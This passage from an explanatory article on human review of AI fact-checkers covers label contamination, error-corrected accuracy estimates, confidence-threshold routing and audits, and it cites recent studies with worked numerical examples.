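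The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI by itself.

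People and AI did better together when each handled a different part of the task. Gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave explanations. These are correlations across very different experiments, so they can't show that dividing the work or adding explanations caused the improvement.

### Testing an AI against labels it has influenced

Suppose a company wants to know how accurate its AI is and treats human labels as the right answers. In the 100-claim example, the true figure is 80%. The AI agrees with people who saw its verdict on 91 claims, with people who saw only evidence on 76, and with unaided people on 62. All three figures are wrong, but the company may be able to correct the last one. If human and AI errors are independent, then

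agreement = ph + (1 − p)(1 − h)

where p is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's. With agreement of 0.62 and h of 0.70, p is (0.62 − 0.30)/0.40, or 80%.

The same correction fails for labels that the AI has influenced. Applied to the people who saw the verdict and were 81% accurate, it gives an AI accuracy of 116%. For the evidence group it gives 93%, because people reading pages the AI selected tend to share its errors. It can fail even for unaided people, giving 100% with the overlapping errors described above. A company therefore needs at least some claims whose answers it already knows from another source, like the hidden claims in the *DeepFact* study.

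In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how much suggested tags change a measured score. They recruited 410 people to tag quotations from community conversations in New York and Boston with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people tagged each quotation, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. Some worked without suggestions, while others saw tags suggested by a language model, either as text or already selected on the screen.

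For the New York quotations, 40% of the tags GPT-4 suggested matched the choices of people who hadn't seen its suggestions. Among people who had seen them, 81% to 87% matched. GPT-4's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missing and unwanted tags, rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Only the human labels differed between the two comparisons. The suggestions didn't save time, though people who saw them also had an extra question to answer.

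Tagging themes is much more subjective than checking facts. Some people may have accepted a tag because it pointed out something they had missed, and there was no government web page to prove a bad suggestion wrong. A reasonable inference is that verdicts on a fact-checking screen would inflate the AI's score in the same way, though probably by less.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found little effect in a much smaller test, in which two people labeled the emotions in short texts. Hiding the model's labels lowered their agreement with the model only slightly and made the work take about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing the labels. With only two people and 40 texts in the first phase, the test can't rule out a sizable effect.

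The *DeepFact* study shows this problem in fact-checking. Its strongest AI checker scored 87.2% on the full set of claims, but that score may be too high because experts had revised the labels after seeing the checker's own verdicts and reasons. However, accuracy on the hidden claims improved with each round, so the AI's influence seems to have moved the labels mostly toward the truth. Without those claims, nobody could have told whether the labels had become more accurate or just closer to the AI's verdicts.

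### Training a model on copied mistakes

AI companies also use human labels to train reward models, which score another model's answers during training so that it learns to give answers that score well. If the people labeling copy an AI's mistake, the reward model may learn to give that mistake a high score.

Suppose the AI's 20 errors in the example are all of one kind, such as claims about which public services are free. People who saw the verdict endorse the AI's wrong answer on 15 of them, so a model trained on their labels would get three wrong labels for every right one on these claims. People who saw only the evidence endorse 8, and unaided people endorse 6. Most of the labels from these two groups are right on these claims, and with enough of them the model could learn the correct pattern. The unaided labels contain more errors overall, so the company would need to buy more of them.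 On these numbers, the evidence-only screen is best for training data, although labels from the verdict screen are slightly more accurate overall.

This is an inference from invented numbers, and the closest direct evidence comes from systems without human raters. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes an AI checker that researchers updated using only the majority vote of its own labels. Its errors could accumulate until it marked every answer correct. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), researchers used the same AI judge to reorder the results of 60 search systems and then score them. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, but only 0.68 to 0.72 when people supplied the labels.

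*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) argues that human raters who merely approve an AI's labels bring a project closer to these cases. It proposes that experts decide what information matters and that the AI only look for it. A simpler precaution is to have people judge before they see the AI's verdict, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did to label multilingual text. An expert later reviewed the disagreements and found that the AI had spotted some examples people had missed. A company that keeps both a person's first label and the revised one can use the first to test the AI and the revised one as its final answer.

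### Sending people only the doubtful claims

When the AI is more accurate than people overall, they can still improve the final answers by checking the claims on which it is weakest. Both Jain and colleagues and Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky got their best results this way. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect a sample of the claims the system will actually handle, and have reliable people label them without seeing the AI's verdicts.
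2. Use part of the sample to choose a confidence threshold. It should be high enough that the AI is more accurate than people above it, and low enough that people are more accurate below it.
3. Fix the threshold and test it on the rest of the sample.
4. Accept the AI's verdict on claims above the threshold, and send the others to people.
5. Regularly pick some of the automated claims at random, and have people check them without seeing the verdict.

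Suppose the AI described earlier checks 1,000 claims. It is right on 95% of the half it is confident about and 65% of the doubtful half, where people are right on 75%. Using the AI for the confident half and people for the doubtful half gives 475 + 375 = 850 right answers. This division improves on the AI alone as long as people are right on more than 65% of the doubtful half.

Step 3 guards against a threshold that worked by luck. Jain and colleagues chose their threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the result. They acknowledge this limitation, though a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied the risk using JEV, a cheap AI judge that passes doubtful cases to a stronger model, GPT-6, instead of to people. With about 100 labeled examples, choosing the threshold by its estimated accuracy carried about a 45%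 risk of losing more than two points. Accepting a threshold only if even a pessimistic estimate of its accuracy was good enough cut the risk to about 5%.

A company may also care more about limiting errors than about average accuracy. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) calculates how many expert evaluations an organization needs to automate as much as possible while controlling the error rate among released answers.

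### Errors that escape the threshold

In the example with 1,000 claims, the AI is confident but wrong on 25, and no person sees them. Better confidence scores reduce this number but don't eliminate it. When Li, Miao and colleagues asked AIs which of two answers was better, 12% to 21% of JEV's errors and 25% to 41% of GPT-6's came with at least 90% confidence. Consulting another AI may not help. The paper cites a study in which three other inexpensive AI judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors.

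Random audits can't catch every confident error, but they can show when such errors become more common. If the AI's "95%" verdicts are right 95% of the time, a company that audits 100 of the 500 automated claims should find about five errors. If the AI starts handling a new topic on which those verdicts are right only 85% of the time, a perfect audit of 100 claims on that topic would find about 15.

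Hiding the verdict is essential here. At the rates in the 100-claim example, people who saw the verdict would catch only about 4 of the 15 errors, and the company might conclude that the AI was still 96% accurate. People who saw only the evidence would catch 9, but they would also raise about 13 false alarms, so someone has to examine each disagreement before counting it as an error.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) includes a small audit in which two of the researchers separately labeled 300 claims without seeing an automatic checker's verdicts. The checker matched their consensus on 84% of the claims. They also found that 24 of the items weren't factual claims at all, a problem that people could easily miss when approving verdicts one by one.

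A company can also test its reviewers by planting wrong verdicts among the real ones and counting how many they catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos without AI help and then again with AI scores, 26 of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Comparing the two sets of ratings shows whether an expert who missed an error had already misjudged the video or abandoned a good judgment after seeing the AI's score. Planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones, though, or reviewers may catch them and still miss real errors.

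### How AI fact-checkers compare with people in 2026

AI fact-checkers are now more accurate than unaided people in most direct comparisons. The last row of this table uses the weakest of Huang and colleagues' three AIs.

| Claims | AI | People without AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from Gemini's answers (Jain and colleagues) | 87.7% | 75.1%, rising to 82.7% with practice |
| Claims from Wikipedia (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky) | 86.4% | 68.9% |
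| Test claims in research reports (Huang and colleagues) | About 73% | 60.8% |

AI checkers can do even better when they only have to decide whether a source supports a claim. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each agreed with one human annotator on at least 94% of 101 claims. Gemini-3 Flash flagged all 46 unsupported claims. But GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that another annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

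Claims from long research reports are harder to check. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 such claims, and an AI agreed with them 69% of the time on whether the cited sources fully supported the claim. The AI was more lenient than the researchers in 85% of the disagreements. Leaving out one system whose claims the researchers found confusing raised agreement to 75%.

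An AI's overall accuracy can also be higher than its accuracy on the claims that matter most. All six models that Niwa and colleagues tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on supplementary details. In the ambulance example, the AI is more likely to be wrong about whether there is a fee than about a background fact in the same answer.

AI output still contains plenty for people to check. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), the newest models from four leading companies had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2% in October 2026 on a test of summarizing a given document. Chatbots do better at answering questions about recent news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that the best were right about 95% of the time, and it argues that a system with so few errors invites more reliance than one that is right 70% of the time.

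Suppose a fact-checking AI is 95% accurate and people behave as they do in the 100-claim example. In every 100 claims, the evidence group would catch three of the AI's five errors and raise about 14 false alarms. Either check starts to make the final answers worse when the AI's accuracy reaches about 83%, so at 95% a routine check of every claim makes sense only if the reviewers are much better than those in the example or a rule requires one.

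Some rules may require a human check. In September 2026, the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed that a person verify the citations and quotations in any filing prepared with generative AI. A reviewer who glances at the AI's "supported" verdict and agrees would add very little, so a screen for this check should open the cited source and make the relevant passage easy to find.

Testing the AI also becomes harder as it improves. Suppose a company audits 400 claims to measure the accuracy of an AI that is right 95% of the time. If its raters are right 70% of the time and their errors are independent of the AI's, the estimate, once corrected for the raters' errors, has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. With experts who are right 95% of the time, the margin is about 3 points. The company would need to audit about 13,000 claims to get within 2 points using the less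 accurate raters.
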